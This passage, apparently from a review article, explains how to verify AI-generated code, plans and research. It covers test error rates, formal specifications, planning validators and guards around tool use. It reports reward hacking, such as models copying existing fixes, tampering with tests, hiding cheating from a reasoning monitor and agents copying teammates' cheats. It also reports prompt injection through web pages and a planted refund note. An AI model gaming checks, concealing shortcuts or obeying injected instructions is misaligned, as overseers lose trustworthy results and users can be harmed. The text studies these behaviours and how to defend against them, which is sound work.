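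The procedure is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Eigner and colleagues tried their tools on two small claims but did not run the audit on them, and they have not measured how many mismatches it finds. In their setup, a single AI writes the formal versions, the back-translations and the audit, so one misreading could affect all three. Using a different model helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications for Rust programs.

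Comparing independent readings has better evidence behind it. In Shashank's system, two models each write a formal version of the same requirement without seeing the program or each other's work. Software then searches for a case that one version accepts and the other rejects. The person only has to judge an example, such as whether 0 is an acceptable answer for the input 5, 3, 7, and doesn't have to read formulas.

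Shashank tested this on four hardware designs. The models wrote 98 formal versions of requirements, all well-formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. Shashank then checked faulty designs against the models' versions. Accepting every requirement that had a proof would have passed 56 of 244 violations, or 23%. Requiring the two versions to agree, taking the other requirements into account, passed none.

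That safety requires more human review. Of the 104 cases with correct designs, the stricter rule accepted only 31 without review, while the simpler rule accepted 92.

All 45 disagreements between the two models pointed to a real error, but the models were also wrong about two of the 11 requirements on which they agreed, because both had misread the same ambiguous sentence. Similarly, if a model misreads a requirement when writing code, the tests it writes for that code can contain the same mistake.

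A gift-card program shows that several models can misread the same rules in the same way. A card could hold at most \$500, loading \$100 or more earned a \$5 bonus, and the program had to refuse "a load that would take it over" the limit. If a customer loads \$495.01 onto an empty card, the load is under the limit, but the bonus brings the balance to \$500.01. Read literally, the rules contradict each other in this case, because the program has to accept the load but adding the bonus breaks the limit. Both models that wrote formal versions of the rules, and all three that wrote programs, counted the bonus towards the limit and refused the load.

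The shop might want that too, but nobody had asked it. The system accepted all three programs, although each violated the literal rule. Shashank then proved the same requirements for call sequences of every length. These proofs succeeded because they relied on the same reading, so they strengthened the evidence for conformance but not for fidelity.

Shashank had another model adopt whichever reading of an ambiguous phrase nobody had chosen, then asked the author about every requirement this affected. This remedy removed the three false acceptances, but it also held back 12 of 87 correct ones across the ten programming tasks. A later version held back three. Shashank designed the remedy after seeing the failure, so it needs testing on new cases.

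Software can find some faults in a specification without knowing what anyone meant. In another of Shashank's tasks, a shop wanted free shipping on orders of \$50 or more and a rule that adding items never lowers the total charge. With shipping at \$4.99, a \$49.99 order costs \$54.98 and a \$50 order costs \$50, so no program can obey both rules. Shashank's system found this pair of orders before any code existed, but it still had to ask the shop which rule to relax.

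### Results without a formal statement

All these aids need a formal statement. In August 2026, each result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had one, because the model that found the results also translated each argument into Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the manuscripts totaled 249 pages. Someone who only wanted to know whether the results were true could skip most of those pages and compare the formal statements and their definitions with the claims.

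OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A day later the company withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results in the release had Lean versions, and that OpenAI warned that some of the others, which had only written arguments, "could have issues". Even at one working day each, a single referee would need about three years to check the 719 remaining manuscripts.

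A Lean version of every main theorem would considerably shorten that work for readers who only need the results. But it might not have caught the sign error. If the theorem was true, a model could have found another route to it, as ChatGPT did with the polynomial, and the mistake would still be in the manuscript for anyone who wants to learn from the argument or build on it.

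## Tests and reviewers that sometimes pass wrong work

A referee reading a long manuscript will miss some sign errors, and a test suite will pass some faulty programs. Most of what language models write gets checks like these, because nobody has formally stated what would make it correct or because a proof would take too much work. How strongly a pass indicates correct work depends on both the checker and what the generator tends to submit.

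### The share of accepted work that is wrong

Let $p$ be the share of a generator's outputs that are right, $s$ the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Out of $N$ outputs, $pN$ are right and the checker accepts $psN$ of them. The remaining $(1-p)N$ are wrong, and the checker accepts $(1-p)fN$ of those. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

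$$W=\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f+ps}.$$

Suppose four generators of different quality each submit 10,000 programs to a good test suite that accepts every right program ($s=1$) and only one wrong program in a hundred ($f=0.01$).

| Share of right programs, $p$ | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
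| 0.1 | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The tests are equally strict in every row. Dividing $W$ by $1-W$ gives the odds that an accepted output is wrong:

$$\frac{W}{1-W}=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{f}{s}.$$

Before the check, the odds that the work is wrong are $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the generator got it right. Passing the check multiplies these odds by $f/s$, where $f$ is the probability that wrong work passes and $s$ is the probability that correct work passes. A sound checker has $f=0$, so work that passes is never wrong ($W=0$) whatever $p$ is, which is why the origin of a proved result need not matter. With any other checker, the generator's reliability matters, even if its inner workings don't. People can estimate $p$ from how often the generator was right on similar tasks.

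The tasks have to be similar. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten standard Linux utilities, including `grep` and `make`, from their manuals. Several AI agents divided the specification, design, coding and review, and a person supervised. Under fuzzing, the AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the current human-written versions, and often more so. But they also cite a study in which agents added features to existing code, and only 23.8% of the best agent's solutions were both correct and secure. A team that took its value of $p$ from the utilities would be far too optimistic about the new features.

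$f$ also depends on the kind of mistake. The AI-written utilities had fewer memory errors than the human-written ones but were more likely to hang, for instance in an infinite loop. Checks developed around human mistakes may have a low $f$ for memory errors and a much higher one for hangs.

Checkers also reject good work, which makes $s$ less than 1. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes automatically collected programming tasks whose tests required a typo in the output or checked something the instructions never mentioned, so a correct program fails them. If $s$ drops to 0.5 in the last row of the table, about two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong.

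### Why wrong answers get better at passing

The formula treats $f$ as fixed, which is reasonable when wrong answers arise by accident but not once the checker's verdicts influence which answers people see.

Repeated attempts are enough to cause trouble. Suppose a task is beyond the generator, so that every attempt is wrong and has a 1% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts passes is

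$$1-0.99^{\,n},$$

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. (If the generator can do the task, extra attempts also give right answers more chances, so retrying does less harm.) Now suppose a generator always succeeds on half of its tasks and never on the other half. With one attempt per task, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the generator may try each task up to 100 times and stops at the first pass, about 39% are.

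Training against a check does more damage because it changes the generator. Developers commonly train coding models by letting them attempt a task, running the tests, and adjusting the weights to make whatever led to a pass more likely. Some wrong programs are ordinary mistakes, which rarely pass. Others are shortcuts, such as a program that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. If a share $h$ of the wrong programs are shortcuts that always pass, then

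$$f=(1-h)\times0.01+h.$$

With $h=0.1$, $f$ is about 11% instead of 1%. A shortcut earns the reward a hundred times as often as an ordinary mistake, so training on tasks that the model can't yet do tends to raise $h$. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The model can do this without intending to deceive anyone, though one that hid flaws on purpose could push $f$ even higher.

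The Qwen Team measured the effect on repair tasks from real software projects. The model gets the code as it stood before a bug was fixed, along with a description of the problem, and hidden tests decide whether its repair works. The team trained one version of a model on the test results alone. For another, they added a monitor that went through the model's commands, the files it opened and its use of the network, and reduced the reward when it found a shortcut such as looking up the project's own fix. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

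| | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

Someone comparing only test results would have picked the model on the left. Late in its training, its pass rate could stay high while the share of passes achieved without a shortcut fell sharply.

A flagged pass doesn't always mean a bad program. A model that finds the project's own fix and copies it may deliver good code, which is enough for someone who only wants the bug fixed. But the pass gives a false idea of $p$ to anyone who wants to know how the model will do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. In a separate analysis by the Qwen Team, attempts that retrieved a finished solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall and 47% for attempts that tampered with the tests.

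The monitor is also evaluated by its own verdicts, so a shortcut it doesn't recognise counts as a clean pass. The team kept adding newly discovered shortcuts to the monitor's list during training, which reduces such misses but can't rule them out. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues of a monitor that read models' written reasoning. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

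Removing access to the answers doesn't stop models from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, with no network access and no trace of later versions in the files. Nearly every model still searched for the existing fix, usually after its own attempt had stalled. Gui thinks models learn this in training environments that leak the answers, which is plausible, but the study observed finished models and not their training.

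Developers can measure $f$ during training by keeping a stricter evaluator that never affects the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes small coding models that are rewarded by a leaky evaluator, while a strict one grades the same submissions only for auditing. If the leaky evaluator passes a share $\rho_L$ and the strict one a share $\rho_S$, the gap $\rho_L-\rho_S$ estimates how much wrong work the leaky one accepts. If developers also use the strict evaluator as a reward, the model can learn its weaknesses too.

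### The same model in different company

Even with fixed weights, a model's tendency to cheat can change with its surroundings. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and forbade them to write code aimed at passing it. Correct code always failed that test, so $s=0$ and $W=1$ in the formula, and every program that passed all the tests was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty.

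Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents cheated more often in teams, and Vaid traced much of the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team agents worked without it, only 4 of 68 did. Other agents' work had the strongest influence. When the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

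Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Two generators facing the same tests can therefore differ enormously in how much wrong work gets through, and a rate measured on agents working alone may be much too low for the same agents in a team. These results don't establish which company's models are more trustworthy, because Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

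Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. Agents can still learn a method from rejected work, so it makes sense to keep that work out of the record.

### Programs that passed their own tests

Developers often have the same model write the program and its tests. In Shashank's code study, three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5) each wrote programs and tests for ten short requests and kept working until the tests passed. Each test suite contained between 18 and 745 tests. All 30 programs passed their own tests, but together they violated the requests 33 times.

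One request was for the shop checkout in which free shipping from \$50 conflicts with the rule that adding items never lowers the total. Each model found a different way out:

- Haiku went on charging for shipping at \$50. An order of \$50.00 costs \$54.98, just like the order one cent smaller, and the customer doesn't get the free shipping.
- Opus lowered the fee just below the threshold. An order of \$49.98 pays 2 cents for shipping and comes to \$50.00, so the total never falls, but the fee is wrong.
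- Sonnet kept both shipping rules and let the total drop by \$4.98 when a customer adds one cent's worth of goods.

The suites had 134, 745 and 196 tests respectively, and each reflected its author's decision. Up to 212 of Opus's 745 tests fail on another model's program. Haiku's tests can't detect a bug that charges for shipping at \$50.00, because Haiku's own program does the same. When a program and its tests are based on the same reading of the request, $f$ for a mistake in that reading is close to 1, and adding more tests from the same author won't help.

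These results do not show that tests written by models always miss faults. Shashank planted a contradiction in every request, so each program had to break some rule, and the 33 violations are not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work. An independent formal reading caught all 72 of the ordinary bugs that Shashank planted in nine of the tasks. The worry is that the passing tests did not show that the model had made a choice on the customer's behalf.

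In 25 of the 30 cases, including all three checkouts, the model's written summary named the conflict. A pipeline that uses only the test results discards this information. In a smaller trial, Shashank used 60 programming problems that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. A model told to ask questions before coding did so for 56 of them, and for only one of the 20 original problems. Asking first takes much less work than formal verification and would probably have caught most of the conflicts in the 30 cases.

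### Independent versions that share a mistake

A second opinion seems like an obvious remedy. If two checkers each pass 1% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both will pass the same wrong answer only once in 10,000 cases. In general, though,

$$\Pr(\text{both pass}\mid\text{wrong})=f_1\times\Pr(\text{second passes}\mid\text{wrong, first passed}),$$

and the last factor can be anything up to 1. If both checkers have the same blind spot, the second adds nothing.

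Software engineers similarly hoped that if several people wrote the same program separately and the system took a majority vote, the correct versions would outvote one person's bug. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People working separately still tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

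Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. In nine of Shashank's ten tasks, all three models resolved the contradiction the same way, and in eight of those nine their programs gave identical answers on every input tried. One request was to show the last four digits of a card number but never more than a quarter of its digits. All three programs showed three digits of a 12-digit number, so a differential test between them would have found no difference. All three models come from one company, so this may overstate how alike models from different developers are.

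Disagreement is more useful. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sampled several programs for the same task from one model and ran them on the same inputs. Let $E$ be the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong answer on a random input, and $I$ the probability that two sampled programs give different answers. When two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so

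$$I\le E+E=2E,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E\ge I/2.$$

If the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's error rate is at least 5%. An auditor can calculate this without knowing any of the right answers.

Across 16 models, disagreement among ten sampled programs per task exposed 69% of the tasks with errors on one benchmark and 66% on another. In the rest, the programs agreed on wrong results. Sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points, which suggests that many of these shared errors are quite stable.

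The inequality assumes that each task has a single right answer. The checkout rules allow rounding exactly half a cent up or down, so two correct programs can disagree. The disagreement would still be useful, because the developer could then ask the shop which way to round.

### People reading generated code

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that reviewers don't get this check on their understanding. If a model writes a change that passes the automatic tests, a reviewer can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it.

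Reviewers are unlikely to notice this on their own. Spinellis cites experiments in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. Other research found that people accept wrong suggestions from automated systems and miss problems that the systems failed to flag. Mistakes in generated code are also hard to spot because a model generates likely text, so they tend to look like good code. For example, the sorting function that drops repeated numbers looks like a textbook quicksort.

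Spinellis argues from general psychology and doesn't report an experiment on code review. The closest evidence is a 2023 study that Shafique and colleagues describe, in which programmers who could consult an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those who couldn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was much weaker than current models, but better models may not fix the programmers' overconfidence.

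A team can partly make up for the missing test by asking the reviewer to predict what the program does on an awkward input before anyone runs it. The sorting function doesn't return 1, 2, 2 for the input 2, 2, 1, so a reviewer who predicts that it will hasn't understood it yet.

### Training on approval and training for legibility

Training a model on reviewers' approval also makes the reviewers less reliable. In an experiment that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues published in 2024, people had limited time to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After training on human approval, the model was right about as often as before ($p$ in the formula), but people accepted more of its wrong answers, so $f$ rose.

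The models in that experiment are old by now, but the Qwen Team ran into a similar problem in 2026 with a model as the reviewer. They trained a model to build web pages and had another model score the pages from screenshots and source code. The trained model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then had software operate each page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, and had the scoring model judge what happened. Code length stayed stable, and the pages scored better on held-out tasks. When an artifact does something, rewarding what it does is safer than rewarding how it looks to a reader.

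OpenAI researchers tried a different response in 2024, called a *prover–verifier game*, which trains a model to write answers that are easy to check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to score whether a written solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, played one of two roles. If $v$ is the verifier's score for a solution, then

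$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}v & \text{for a helpful prover whose solution is correct}\\ v & \text{for a sneaky prover whose solution is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

and provers scored badly if they failed to play their part. The researchers alternated between training the provers and retraining the verifier on their latest solutions, so that a trick that worked in one round would be less likely to work in the next.

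As the game went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training for legibility also reduced accuracy, as the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be right.

The helpful half of the result is encouraging, since a solution that people can judge quickly raises $s$ and lowers $f$. The sneaky half is a warning that the same kind of training can produce persuasive errors if it rewards wrong answers. The researchers could avoid that only because they had an answer key showing which solutions to reward. Training on approval fails when the people giving the rewards have no key and can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and the game doesn't solve that problem. It may still help if legibility learned on problems with known answers carries over to others, but school mathematics is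 very different from the code and research that people now ask models to produce.

### Models judging work with no formal standard

Models can be strict reviewers when the rule is clear, as the 1 in 172 figure for Vaid's reviewer suggests, but they are less dependable when the rule needs interpretation. Shashank asked models for a product-launch email with a greeting, three sentences about features, a sentence about the benefit of each feature, and a body of fewer than seven sentences. Taken literally, these requirements add up to at least seven sentences, so no email can meet them all. A Claude Opus judge with a checklist passed all three emails it saw on every item. It had decided not to count the greeting, which is a defensible reading, but it didn't say so.

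A judge that does well on average can also often be wrong about individual cases. The Qwen Team had models score web pages by eight generators on 671 tasks, using checklists of about 26 items each. The models' rankings of the generators were close to the human ranking, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 means the same order. But on 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Such scores may be good enough for choosing a generator, but not for deciding whether to publish a particular page.

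Research proposals are even harder to check, since there is nothing to run. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. A Claude model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters were confident.

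The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each score had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the two figures come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same question focus too much on how well each one answers it. That would be a fairly specific fault, which developers might be able to correct.

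The 77% human figure applies to pairs on which confident people had already discussed the proposals and ended up far apart. Before the researchers talked to each other, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely better than chance, so the result doesn't show that a single researcher would easily beat the best model. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which of the proposed projects would have produced better research.

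General ability also doesn't seem to help a model much in judging work that has no check. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a different benchmark, on choices that come up in the middle of long research and engineering tasks. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, which is considerably better than the similar score on the previous benchmark. A model gets credit only if it picks the better option whichever one it sees first, so random guessing would score about 25%.

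For research proposals, a model's approval is still worth very little. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones, and one proposal in ten is good. Then

$$W=\frac{0.9\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6}\approx0.86,$$

so 86% of the accepted proposals are bad, compared with 90% if nobody had judged them at all. A laboratory that wanted AI systems to choose its safety research would be relying almost entirely on the quality of the proposals, and therefore on the generator.

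## Plans, and programs that replace the model at run time

Nobody has a rule for telling a good research proposal from a bad one, but some plans are much easier to judge. If people have written down what each action requires and changes, software can check whether a plan reaches its goal, whether or not a language model proposed it.

### Checking a plan step by step

In the standard formal setting, a *state* is the set of facts that are true at some moment. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a list of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$. Starting from the initial state $s_0$, it is valid for a goal $G$ if, at every step $i$,

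$$\mathrm{pre}(a_i)\subseteq s_{i-1},\qquad s_i=\bigl(s_{i-1}\setminus\mathrm{del}(a_i)\bigr)\cup\mathrm{add}(a_i),$$

and $G\subseteq s_n$ at the end. Here $\mathrm{add}(a_i)$ and $\mathrm{del}(a_i)$ are the facts that the action makes true and false.

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. In the version used in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), the hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, take it off another block, or stack it on another block. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a *clear* block, one with nothing on top.

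Suppose A sits on B, B sits on C, and D is alone on the table. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. A model proposes six steps:

| Step | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take A off B | A is on B, A is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A, B is clear |
| 2. Put A on the table | The hand holds A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty |
| 3. Take B off C | B is on C, B is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B, C is clear |
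| 4. Stack B on D | The hand holds B, D is clear | B is on D, D is not clear, the hand is empty |
| 5. Pick up C | C is on the table, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C |
| 6. Stack C on A | The hand holds C, A is clear | C is on A, the hand is empty |

Every precondition holds when its step begins, and both parts of the goal are true at the end. The check takes 16 lookups, 14 for preconditions and two for the goal. If the model had left out step 2, the check would fail at step 3 because the hand would still be holding A.

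Researchers commonly use a program called VAL to check whether a plan is valid. Howey and Long (2003) explain in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that they could build it because an international planning competition had settled what counts as a valid plan in PDDL, the field's standard language for describing actions and goals.

### Finding a plan is harder than checking one

The work of checking a plan grows in proportion to its length. If no action has more than $k$ preconditions, checking a plan with $n$ steps takes at most $nk$ lookups, plus those for the goal.

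Finding a plan can be far harder. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in this setting, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This remains true even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

Some plans are also extremely long. A planning task might start with a row of 40 switches, all off, and have the goal of turning them all on. Each switch has an action that can be used only when that switch is off and every switch to its right is on. The action turns that switch on and all those to its right off. With three switches, the only way to reach the goal is to count in binary from 000 to 111, through 001, 010 and so on, which takes seven steps. With 40 switches, it takes $2^{40}-1$ steps, or about 1.1 trillion.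 The task description fits on a page, but a validator that checked a million steps a second would need almost 13 days to check the plan.

Deciding whether such a plan exists still takes little memory, because the computer never has to write the plan down. Bylander's method tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks each half the same way. It stores only one halfway state for each level of halving, so a plan of a trillion steps requires storing about 40 states, but the search may take an extremely long time.

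A plan is a good certificate only when it is reasonably short. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest version of STRIPS planning, in which every action has one precondition and one effect. Even there, nobody knows whether every solvable task has a short plan. In Blocksworld, short plans always exist, because the hand can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up, using at most four actions per block.

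### Language models as planners

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models could not plan by themselves but could usefully guess plans for a sound validator to check. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus did better in Blocksworld, solving 59% of 600 tasks, but solved none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects.

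In the LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan, and a set of critics checks it and returns feedback, which can range from "try again" to a list of every error. With VAL as the critic, success rose within 15 rounds to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a logistics task, but only to about 10% in the disguised Blocksworld. Because VAL is sound, it rejects invalid plans no matter how many times the model tries.

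Soundness has to come from outside the model. Kambhampati and colleagues also report an experiment in which GPT-4 judged its own attempts at colouring graphs, a problem like colouring a map. It did worse than when it just gave its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

The claim that models can't plan is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks from eight planning domains and checked every plan with the plan validator VAL. The study compared the models with conventional planning programs, which had 30 minutes per task. It also included a version in which random strings replaced all the names, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

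| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. In a domain about lifts, GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps. A conventional planner typically solves a task in seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. It therefore makes little sense to use a model where a conventional planner works.

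The validator is still useful with these better models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, so its success in the first would have been a poor guide to its reliability in the second. With VAL in place, a failure means that the user gets no plan instead of a bad one.

### What a valid plan can still get wrong

Kambhampati and colleagues point out that VAL guarantees a plan only according to the model of the world it is given. In their framework, a language model helps draft that model, which lists actions, preconditions and effects, and human experts correct and approve it. If they miss a precondition, such as a limit on how heavy a block the hand can lift, the real hand may get stuck halfway through a valid plan.

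A missing effect can be worse because nothing stops the plan. When moving a company's files to a new server, the formal description might say only that deleting the originals removes them from the old server. The formalism assumes that an action changes nothing except its listed effects. "The accounts department can open its files" therefore stays true in the formal description after the deletion, even though the department still uses the old server and can't open them.

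One remedy is to add general rules, such as "a department can open its files only if its server holds them", from which software can infer further effects. Bylander studied this extension and noted a difficulty called the ramification problem. For example, if a rule requires at least one of three pumps to be running and an action switches off the only one that is, the rule implies that another pump starts, but not which one. Bylander's version settles this by ranking the facts in advance, but the pump that actually starts may not be the one the ranking selects.

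Goals of this kind also describe only the final state. A plan that copies the payroll into a public folder, works on it there and deletes the copy ends in the same state as one that never exposes it. The validator accepts both unless somebody has written a ban on such copying into the actions' preconditions. All of this is the familiar problem of whether a formal statement matches what people meant, except that the statement now has to describe the world as well as the goal. One description serves every plan in its domain, though, so people can reasonably spend a lot of time getting it right.

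Many plans have no formal description. A model's plan for a wedding may list sensible steps in a sensible order, but no software can confirm that the hall and the caterer are free on the same day. Kambhampati and colleagues think that early claims about planning ability often mistook this kind of general knowledge for plans that somebody could carry out. They cite buyers who were disappointed by travel guides written mostly by language models.

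Partial checks can improve plans. Kambhampati and colleagues used critics to check travel plans against constraints such as the budget, and the success rate rose about sixfold within ten rounds, though from a very low base. They compare this with space missions, where each specialist can say only that they have no objection from their own point of view. A plan that passes every critic may still fail for a reason nobody thought to check.

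### Auditing one program or every output

So far, the model has produced a new plan for each task. It can instead write a program that handles a whole class of tasks, and people can then run that program without the model.

*Compiled AI* (2026) describes such a system for business workflows. The model writes code once, the code goes through security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks, and ordinary software then runs it for each transaction. Writing the program uses about as many tokens as handling 17 transactions directly with the model. If running the program uses none, the system should reduce token use over 1,000 transactions by a factor of about $1000/17\approx59$. The reported factor is 57.

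The cost of human auditing works in a similar way. If auditing a program takes $R$ hours, checking one of the model's answers takes $r$ hours, and there are $N$ cases, then auditing the program is cheaper when

$$R<Nr.$$

Suppose a company has to assign 10,000 invoices a year to accounts. Checking one assignment takes a minute, and auditing a program that does the job takes six hours, so auditing the program takes less time once there are more than 360 invoices. Checking all 10,000 assignments would take about 167 hours. If the company changes the program every month and audits each version, the 12 audits take 72 hours a year, less than half as long.

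But someone auditing the program has to consider invoices that nobody has seen yet, whereas someone checking an assignment only has to decide whether one invoice belongs in one account. A mistake the program's auditor misses will recur on every similar invoice. The program is also fixed, so unlike the model, it can't respond sensibly to an invoice its author didn't anticipate. It would be wise to have it stop and refer such invoices to a person.

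Writing a program first can be worthwhile even for a single use. An AI agent that browses the web may read a page containing planted instructions, for instance to send money to a stranger, and follow them. Researchers call this *prompt injection*. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a system called Baya, in which the model writes a program for the task before it visits any site. In 616 of 627 runs, no website content reached a model while the program was running. In the other 11, a model read some content, but it had no access to tools and could only return a value to a program whose possible actions were already fixed. A planted instruction could make that value wrong, but it couldn't add a payment to the program. Baya improves security, though anyone auditing it still has a new program to check for every task.

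Other designs leave more to the model. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes that a program should control the workflow, enforce its rules and call the model only for steps that need reasoning. People can audit the rules in advance, but not the full sequence of calls, because the model's judgments can require further work during the run.

### Guards that hold whatever the model proposes

When people can't audit every action in advance, they can put a guard between the model and its tools. The model proposes an action, and ordinary code decides whether it happens. For an assistant that handles refunds, part of the guard might look like this:

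```python
def allowed(call, log):
    if call.tool != "refund":
        return True
    return (log.identity_checked
            and log.confirmed_order == call.order
            and log.confirmed_amount == call.amount)
```

The log records which checks the customer has passed and which refund they have confirmed. The model must not be able to write to the log, or it could record a confirmation that never happened.

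Shashank's Formal Context Protocol, the system that compares independent readings of a request, can also analyse a guard of this kind. It treats the model's proposal as an input that could be anything at all, and puts each rule into one of three classes:

- A rule is *enforced* if it holds whatever the model proposes.
- A rule is *delegated* if some proposal would violate it, but it holds for as long as the model's own proposals respect it.
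- A rule is *broken* if it can fail even when the model's proposals respect it, which means that the surrounding code is at fault.

The code above enforces the rule "Refund only the amount the customer confirmed." Without the last condition, it would delegate that rule to the model. If a customer confirmed \$40 and the model then proposed a refund of \$400, the guard would allow it. Nobody would notice this flaw while the model kept copying the amount correctly.

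Shashank tested the method on an assistant for an online store's returns desk, with seven tools and nine rules that software could check. A 91-line guard enforced eight of the rules. The ninth was impossible to satisfy because it conflicted with another instruction. A customer who pressed the "Talk to a human" button was supposed to reach a person at once, but the assistant also had to ask whether they needed anything else before ending the conversation. Without a guard, every rule was delegated, and the software's first example of a possible violation was a \$406 refund in the opening turn.

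Shashank also planted eight one-line bugs in the guard. Six turned an enforced rule into a delegated one, so they would have no visible effect until the model broke the rule.

Ordinary testing would have missed most of this. Three Claude models played the assistant in 18 conversations, and the guard never had to block a proposal. All three ignored a planted note saying that a refund was pre-approved and needed no confirmation. These results are good evidence about those models in those conversations, but a proof that a rule is enforced also covers a different model, or the same model facing a more persuasive note.

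The guard did have to act when a customer failed the identity check twice. The rules required a transfer to a person, but all three models only explained the problem, so the code made the transfer. A guard that only blocks actions can enforce prohibitions, but enforcing a required action takes code that acts when the model doesn't.

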